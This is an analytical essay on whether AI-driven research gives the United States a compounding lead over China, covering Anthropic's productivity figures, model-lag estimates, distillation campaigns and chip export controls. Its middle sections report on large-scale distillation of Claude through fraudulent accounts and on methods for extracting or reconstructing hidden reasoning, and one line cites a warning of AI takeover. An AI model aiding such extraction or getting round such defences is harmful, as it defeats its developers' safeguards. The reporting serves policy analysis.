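Extra chips help less if the AI agents running on them can't work well in large groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam looked at experiments in which many agents worked in parallel. They solved many problems faster, but on problems too hard for a single agent, the gains from adding more agents shrank quickly. If breakthroughs in AI research mostly depend on solving such problems, ten times as many agents may bring much less than ten times the progress. Naam admits that the data are limited and that better ways of dividing up the work could change his conclusion.

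Data may be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but that learning other work may require data from the real world. More chips alone wouldn't supply that data. China might even have the advantage in some areas, such as manufacturing, because it has more factories to collect data from. The United States would also find it harder to keep such data from China than to withhold chips.

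Because of these differences, progress might accelerate in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration, in tasks that are easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A leader might then pull well ahead in finding software flaws but only slightly ahead in designing drones.

They also expect "growth spurts". If AI can improve only one of two processes that each make up half the cost of training, the total cost can fall by no more than half. A leader would jump ahead while AI was finding the easy savings and then slow down, giving the follower time to find the same savings.

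Even strong self-improvement takes time, because developers have to train, test and deploy each new model before it can help build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that AI capabilities can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each cycle falls rapidly towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential without that. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the outcome also depends on how much a better model helps research, how fast further improvements become harder, and how long it takes before the model can help.

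How much a lead is worth depends on the time between model generations. If a new generation takes three and a half months, a follower seven months behind is two generations behind. If AI shortens that to one month, the same lag is seven generations, and the leader has had seven chances to use a better model to build the next. But if each generation still takes months to train, that limits how quickly any lead can grow.

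### What Anthropic has measured inside the company

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its value.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of this, and an influential trial from early 2025 found that AI slowed down the experienced programmers who used it. The tools have improved greatly since then, but technical workers in a 2026 survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

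Tests with a fixed goal don't depend on people's impressions. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The results are useful for comparing the models, but the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

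The more open-ended trial tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the agents by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, working for a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. This is the same problem with small experiments as before, and agents can't solve it just by running more of them.

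Anthropic has also tried to measure models' judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and had models suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

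Faster programming doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their current speed, the work as a whole would go only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

In September Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a project that Claude leads may not finish any sooner than one led by a person. The report Anthropic published in September with Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, while Amodei wrote around the same time that progress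 had become drastically faster. Both could be true if the pace had less than doubled, or had risen too recently to count as sustained.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch index to estimate how strong the loop is. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI had no effect on research productivity at the start of that period and had quadrupled it by the end, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over that period to reach the 15% threshold.

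They think the real figure is below 9%, because the fourfold gain was self-reported by Anthropic's staff. But the figure is an average, and they expect a point to be worth more now than at the beginning. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started under 1%, so it may have grown from almost nothing to a moderate amount, but companies don't usually give scarce chips to something that isn't helping.

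Two members of the team wrote in a research note for METR (2026), the nonprofit where they measure what AI can do, that the calibration was "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. He did see one possible sign of faster progress, which was that compute prices might have been rising. If algorithms improve quickly while chips remain scarce, each chip becomes more valuable.

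These estimates matter for the contest with China even if the loop never sustains itself. At 15 points a year, a seven-month lead is about 9 points. If each point adds 9% to productivity, researchers using the leader's models would be slightly more than twice as productive as researchers using the follower's. The true difference is probably smaller, because 9% is probably too high and Chinese researchers have sometimes been able to use American models.

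A weak loop also magnifies advantages that come from elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is 0.6 of their 15% threshold, so each improvement eventually produces 0.6 times as much further progress. Suppose more chips give one country software twice as efficient as its rival's, and both countries have loops of this strength. On a logarithmic scale, the loop adds 0.6 of that advantage, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original. A twofold advantage therefore eventually becomes about 5.7-fold (2^2.5) if nobody copies. Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would turn a twofold advantage into only a 2.2 to 2.4-fold one.

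The calculation is rough, but it shows why people who agree that there is no runaway loop today can disagree about how much the feedback matters. Chip controls would do considerably more than keep chips out of China if the feedback strength were 0.6, but little more if it were 0.1. If the productivity gain rose from 9% per point to 14%, still short of the threshold, the multiplier would rise from 2.5 to 15.

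### The evidence from late 2026

METR later examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company and found that it had sped up in late 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

This is stronger evidence than a poll of employees, because METR was trying to explain a change in the models themselves. It is still hard for outsiders to check, because METR used Anthropic's private version of the capabilities index and other unpublished data. METR also presented the 80% as a guess. Leighton Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. If so, the September finding of no sustained doubling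 may already be out of date.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated but emphasise its cost. As Noahpinion describes their work, each unit of progress has taken more research spending than the one before, and their model suggests that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. On their account, much of the recent speed comes from increased spending and would fade if spending stopped growing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems within about three years, and he expects a similarly sudden change.

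In August 2025, the median expert put the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029 at 20%, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 8%. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, describes how several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after METR published its report, and how the researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Zvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complains that METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so people who took the companies seriously should already have changed their minds.

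The acceleration at Anthropic is limited evidence about a national lead because it concerns only one company. In the invented cases above, doubling the speed of research leads to a lag of 4, 8 or 16 months, depending on whether the follower's research and copying also speed up. If Chinese laboratories get a similar boost from their own models, Anthropic could be improving twice as fast without increasing the United States' lead.

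### Why AI companies keep overtaking one another

Competition among American companies offers a partial test of whether leads compound, because AI has taken over more of their research as they have competed. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model has led for nearly as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

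In many of those 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead seems to have passed from one company to another only about eight times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, took first place in November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about three weeks later. Some of the differences in score are also too small to mean much. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points.

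People's ratings of the leading models are just as close. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) found the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another on a chess-style rating scale. With a 25-point gap, people comparing two answers would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 53% of the time.

OpenAI did not pull away from its rivals in 2023, and no other company has done so since, even as AI's share of the work grew. This suggests that having the best model is not enough to keep the lead. But the biggest changes at Anthropic date from 2026, so they have had little time to affect the rankings. Epoch also scores models that the public can use, so a company that kept its best model for its own researchers could have a larger lead than the index shows. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners.

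A better reply for Anthropic is that the leading American companies have broadly similar amounts of compute, can hire one another's engineers, and often learn within weeks what a competitor has achieved. In the model, gL and gF are close and c is high, so no lead should last. The United States and China are much further apart in chips, and some ideas may take longer to spread between the two countries than between companies in San Francisco. The companies' record is therefore good evidence that a head start doesn't compound by itself, but it can't rule out a growing lead for a country that has far more chips and keeps its methods secret.

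## How far China is behind, and how it keeps up

The gap between American and Chinese AI developers has not widened so far, though it should be widening if having far more chips causes a lead to compound. Most estimates since early 2025 put China between four and ten months behind, and the latest ones are near the lower end.

### Several ways to count the months

Amodei calculated DeepSeek-V3's lag of seven to ten months from training dates. When he wrote in January 2025, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months earlier. Sonnet was still ahead on many tests, so Amodei considered the comparison fair. A reply on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO*, objected that the Sonnet that beat V3 at programming was a more recent version. The two versions score differently on Epoch AI's index, with the June 2024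 Sonnet at 130 and the October 2024 Sonnet at 134. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scores about 136.5, so by that measure DeepSeek overtook the newer Sonnet about five months after its release.

Epoch AI measures the lag across the whole field. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It grows by a day each day until a new Chinese model shortens it. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. When the data end in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

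Later estimates mainly cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. In April the US government's testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

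| Estimate | Date | Lag | Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | 7–10 months | Compares the training dates of DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Every other Chinese developer |
| Epoch AI, US and China | Data to December 2025 | 7 months on average | Matches index scores by release date | Models that companies haven't released |
| US testing centre, via Axios | April 2026 | About 8 months | Government assessment of DeepSeek's newest model | Every other Chinese developer |
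| Anthropic | May 2026 | "At least several months" | Refers to estimates without naming them | Any upper limit |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Compares index scores | Closed Chinese models and unreleased models |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | July 2026 | 4–7 months | Finds the older closed models that perform about as well | Closed Chinese models and unreleased models |

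The measured lag depends on how one counts, so the shorter figures don't prove that China is catching up. Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.1 in April 2026. It scored 149.9 on Epoch's index, level with the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. But the best American score stayed near 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November. Epoch measures the US–China gap from the last day when the best American model was no better than the Chinese one, which gives a lag of less than five months. Similarly, Epoch's average lag of four months for open-weight models corresponds to a gap of 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight months apart.

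In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, Kimi ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which was only about two months old. But votes on ordinary questions are a poor test of whether a model can do research that takes days. Standard tests can also overstate the ability of a model that has seen similar questions in training. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to unfamiliar tasks, citing Yi, whose score fell on new questions. One model's result is weak evidence, but if other Chinese models show the same pattern, China is further behind than most of the estimates suggest.

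### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Release dates may also understate the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The correction is simple:

true lag = public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

If American companies hold a model for three months before release and Chinese companies for one, a public lag of seven months becomes a true lag of nine. ChinaTalk also adds two months to Epoch's figure, though this is a personal estimate.

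The correction matters more as AI does more of the research, because a company can use its best model to build the next one before anyone outside has tried it. But if companies always hold their models back for the same length of time, a lag that is steady in the public figures is still steady after the correction. The public figures could conceal a compounding lead only if American companies kept holding their models back for longer and longer. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a step toward longer delays.

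### Learning from the leader's answers

The think tank CNAS (2026) names three ways for China to close the gap: getting more computing power, industrial espionage and distillation. Distillation has the best evidence, partly because DeepSeek published an experiment in which it trained smaller models, made by Alibaba, on the outputs of its own model R1. The largest of these scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science.

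Distillation transfers some skills with much less compute than others. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that it cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on the science test and at least a hundredfold on the mathematics test. He thinks the reduction across a broad range of abilities is probably severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage in compute but not close it. A developer that wants a strong reasoning model also has to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

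Some Chinese companies may need distillation more than others. The blog Interconnected argued that independent laboratories use it because they are short of good data, whereas a laboratory inside a large technology company can draw on data from the company's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic hadn't publicly accused any of the big companies, though Anthropic later accused Alibaba.

### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

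In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges and concentrated on programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at around the same time, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

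In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic put the figure at more than 151 million between May and July. The daily average rose from 640,000 in the first count to about 1.6 million in the second, though Anthropic may also have become better at recognising Alibaba's accounts. Anthropic treated more than 3,500 accounts as a single operation because they had sent Claude the same instruction, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

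The September report accused at least seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists more than 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu in June and July. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

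According to Anthropic, Alibaba had also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to work on model design. If so, as well as copying some of Claude's abilities, Alibaba was gaining some of the research speedup that is supposed to put the leader further ahead.

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, and Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in them. But two days before the September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting data from American models since 2024. The accusations are therefore probably broadly right. It is much less certain how much the Chinese models gained, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure what a model learned from them.

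China's Commerce Ministry said that US officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). NDTV reports that China also accused Washington of a "double standard" and promised to retaliate if the United States took further action against Chinese companies. Anthropic could face a similar charge. Alongside its complaint, Fortune (2026) noted that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. This weakens Anthropic's moral position but doesn't affect whether distillation helps China keep up.

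### How much hiding the reasoning helps

A model's written-out reasoning is especially useful to anyone trying to copy the model because it contains the steps as well as the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning and run software that looks for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut extraction by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

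Even a 99% cut in the data that companies collect from Claude might leave enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens. One percent of that is about 12 billion, three times what the R1 experiment needed. Copying a newer model over a wider range of tasks would probably take more, but the example suggests that companies were collecting far more than the minimum.

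Copiers can also manage without the reasoning. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from questions, answers and short summaries, and models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. In programming, much of the useful information is visible because a customer has to see which files the model changes and which tests it runs. A copier can run the code to see whether it works, then train a model on the code that does. According to ChinaTalk, programming is where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to the Americans. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

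Better defences can still slow a follower down by limiting it to copying older models. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model, found it too difficult, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. China's government might also reduce the copying. Chinese merchants resell access to Claude through foreign servers, and NDTV reports that regulators are worried about data leaking abroad this way.

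### Ideas, second-hand data and theft

Knowing that something works helps others reproduce it, even without the details. After OpenAI released o1, the first of the new reasoning models, several companies made their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for its reasoning model, R1, as OpenAI had for o1, though the o1 figure is little better than a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

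Engineers also spread ideas when they change jobs or talk to one another. But American companies can learn from Chinese ones too, by reading the papers and studying the models they publish. Using a new idea also takes time. If a training run takes three months, a follower that understood a new American model on the day of its release would still need three months to match it. With public lags of four to eight months, Chinese developers may have few months left to gain by copying faster.

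Buying second-hand data is a less well-known way for Chinese laboratories to keep up. American companies pay high prices for specialised datasets and for reinforcement learning practice problems, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical laboratories waits and pays a tenth of the price, so it gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else. Measures against distillation would not stop these purchases.

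Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would be much faster than any of these, because it would give China the leader's current abilities at once. This is a serious objection to relying on export controls, since a few hackers or one employee could steal the United States' first powerful model even if millions of chips were kept out of China.

The best answer to the threat of theft is Amodei's point that a thief short of chips could run fewer copies of the model. With a sixteenth of the chips, China could run about a sixteenth as many. His argument that a stolen model is hard to build on is less reassuring once the model can do AI research, because the thief could use it to develop its successor. One theft wouldn't end an advantage in chips, but repeated thefts would leave the United States ahead only in the number of copies it could run. If a government kept a stolen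 model for its own hackers, the model would not appear in any public ranking, so the estimates of the lag would not include it.

### What sixteen times the compute should buy

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how far behind China would be without distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the institute starts from the finding that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. It concludes from past improvements in capabilities with compute that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

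The step from compute to months depends on how fast the field is moving. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, an advantage of k times is worth

lag in months = 12 × ln k / ln G.

A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months only if G is about 13. This would be true, for example, if each year developers used a little over four times as much compute and their methods became three times as efficient. Recovering 6.5 months would then be equivalent to having four times as many chips. This is consistent with Epoch's judgement that distillation saves several times the compute, though both estimates rely heavily on the same experiments with R1.

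The formula can also be used to check the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure. The 11-fold compute advantage that the company expects from tighter controls would give a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would require an advantage of about 170 times. If the field moved more slowly, the same compute advantage would give a longer lead. With G at 4, a 16-fold advantage would give two years. But Anthropic expects progress to speed up. If progress became twice as fast in both countries, a 16-fold advantage would give only 6.5 months, even without distillation.

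The estimate agrees with the observed lag, which is encouraging but may be partly luck. The Institute for Progress counts only distillation, so if published ideas and second-hand data also help, something else in the calculation must be wrong. ChinaTalk estimates that all forms of fast following together reduce China's lag by more than 6.5 months, and that unreleased models add two months to the American lead. These figures put China about nine months behind now and more than 15 months behind without fast following, though ChinaTalk's own summary gives 13 to 14 months for the latter.

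### The possibility that Chinese laboratories are simply good

A simpler explanation is that Chinese developers stay close because they are good at their work. Amodei made part of this case in his DeepSeek essay, where he praised V3's "genuine and impressive innovations", most of them in engineering. DeepSeek had found a better way to manage the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes an answer, and had gone further than others with a design that uses only part of the model for each word. He called the company's engineers "very talented" and took no position on whether they had distilled Western models.

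Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that some Chinese models are no longer just inferior copies. An April 2026 White House memo said that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and points to GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills. A model can't surpass its teacher at something by imitation alone, so the developer must have added something of its own.

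Skill can explain how a developer does well with few chips, but Epoch AI sees little reason to expect such a developer to improve faster than one with many. American laboratories can run more experiments, and they pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. They were also the first to develop most of the important ideas, including reasoning models. Scarcity may make Chinese engineers more careful with compute, but American companies can adopt the methods those engineers discover. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that a shortage of chips hurts a country's whole AI industry more than it hurts any single training run. A developer can therefore have enough chips to train one impressive model while the country remains short of them for everything else.

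Turning millions of stolen answers into a strong model also takes good engineers, and copying saves them time to spend on their own ideas. The evidence so far doesn't show very precisely how much skill and copying each contribute. If the new defences work and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, copying was important. If the lag stays the same, either the engineers didn't need to copy or they found a way round the defences.

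### What a steady lag says about compounding

China has stayed about seven months behind the United States, which is evidence that the American lead, measured in time, has not begun to compound. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI did little of the research for most of that period. The gap in capability has probably still widened, because both countries have been improving faster and seven months now covers more progress.

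The chip figures make the steady lag harder to explain. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and he expected the difference to grow greatly. At the rate implied by the Institute for Progress, a two- or threefold advantage in chips gives a lead of three to five months, and a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of 13 months. If the chip gap grew that much, the lag should have lengthened noticeably unless Chinese companies were also copying more. But Amodei's figure describes one unusually well-supplied company, and new chips take time to produce better models. Epoch guesses, with little confidence, that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, which would explain the steady lag without any increase in copying. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has suggested that the gap between American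 and Chinese AI may be widening.

Anthropic can reasonably say that distillation has hidden part of the American advantage. But on the Institute for Progress's figures, stopping distillation completely would raise China's lag from about 6.5 months to 13, where it would stay. The extra months would be useful to Washington, but they would be a one-time gain from owning more chips. A lag that kept growing past 13 months while the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same would be evidence that the advantage was compounding.

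## Whether export controls keep the chip gap open

A 13-month lead would last only as long as Chinese developers stayed as short of chips as they are now. The United States has tried to limit their supply through export controls since 2022, but it has changed the rules almost every year, and Chinese companies have found ways around most versions.

### The rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, barred companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The chip rule covered only products that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections and sold China versions that computed as fast as the originals, including the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS closed this loophole a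 year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licensing rules to 43 countries to catch sales through middlemen.

Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip, to stay within the new limits. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule treated 18 close partners more leniently and limited how many chips most other countries could buy. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains.

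In April 2025 the new administration began requiring a license for the H20, and Nvidia warned of $5.5 billion in charges, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hits Out At US Chip Export Controls* (2025). The administration let sales resume in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue.

That December Trump went further and offered China the H200, which Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. By the measure BIS uses, an H200 has almost seven times the computing power of an H20. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China could receive at most half the quantity shipped to American customers, and the chips had to be tested in the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

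Beijing then became the obstacle to sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of the Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped". Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related chips for the quarter to October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Those sales can't include most of the stranded chips, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be about $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price.

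On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to limit Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips in data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the diffusion rule.

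Congress was close to tightening export controls further in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that its leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which is one generation newer than the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply US controls to foreign toolmakers.

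### What Anthropic asked for

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan, that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip and take stronger measures against smuggling through other countries. These included lowering the limit on how many chips buyers in most countries could order without a license, which was then about 1,700 H100s. In its April comment on the diffusion rule, Anthropic supported tight controls but proposed letting countries with good security outside the 18 closest partners buy more chips. Anthropic said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark told the House committee on competition with China that very powerful AI might be about 18 months away, and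 asked for stronger chip controls and more government testing of models.

Chhabra gave the Senate a longer list of recommendations that December. He praised the administration for keeping Blackwell chips from China and urged it to hold back H200-class chips from any company as well. He said that if AI kept progressing at its current rate, people would come to see looser controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He also wanted allies to stop supplying parts and servicing to advanced Chinese chip factories, and the government to close off China's access to rented chips.

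A week later Trump approved the H200 sales. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The comparison fits his view of what AI will become better than it fits the chips. A single H200 can do very little, unlike a nuclear weapon that can destroy a city, and the danger he fears requires hundreds of thousands of chips and a model worth running on them. In June Amodei called the Match and Overwatch bills "a good first step".

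A compounding lead matters more to some of these requests than to others. Withholding H200s in 2026 slows Chinese laboratories in 2026 and 2027, which helps anyone who wants a buffer for safety work. If leads compound, withholding the chips is more valuable, because China also loses the later improvements they would have helped it find. Withholding chipmaking equipment takes years to have its full effect, because a factory has to install the machines and learn to use them before it produces many chips. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 and whoever has it first stays ahead, equipment controls come too late to matter much. They make more sense if powerful AI takes longer or the contest continues after it arrives.

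| Request | Why a compounding lead would matter | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep H20 and H200 chips from China | Each chip withheld would also cost China later improvements | BIS can license H200s; Nvidia has stopped shipping them |
| Stop smuggling through other countries | The same, if smugglers move enough chips to affect research | Five more countries need licenses; the tracking bill is pending |
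| Stop Chinese companies renting chips abroad | The same, and rented chips can be as good as any in America | Rule in force since November |
| Restrict chipmaking equipment | Little, if the lead becomes permanent before the controls take full effect | Match Act pending |

The Overwatch and Match Acts would not give Anthropic everything it wanted. As Eastland describes the final texts, the Overwatch Act would ban chips from Blackwell-class upward, leaving the H200 to case-by-case licensing. Lawmakers also softened the Match Act. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the bill now only requires them to get American permission.

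### How big the gap is

The best evidence for the controls is that China's chipmakers produce very little computing power by American standards. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures match an analysis that Chris McGuire, a former official in Biden's White House, published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire compared the two companies' product plans and estimated how many chips each could make. His comparison excludes other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, as well as Google and Amazon, which make their own AI chips.

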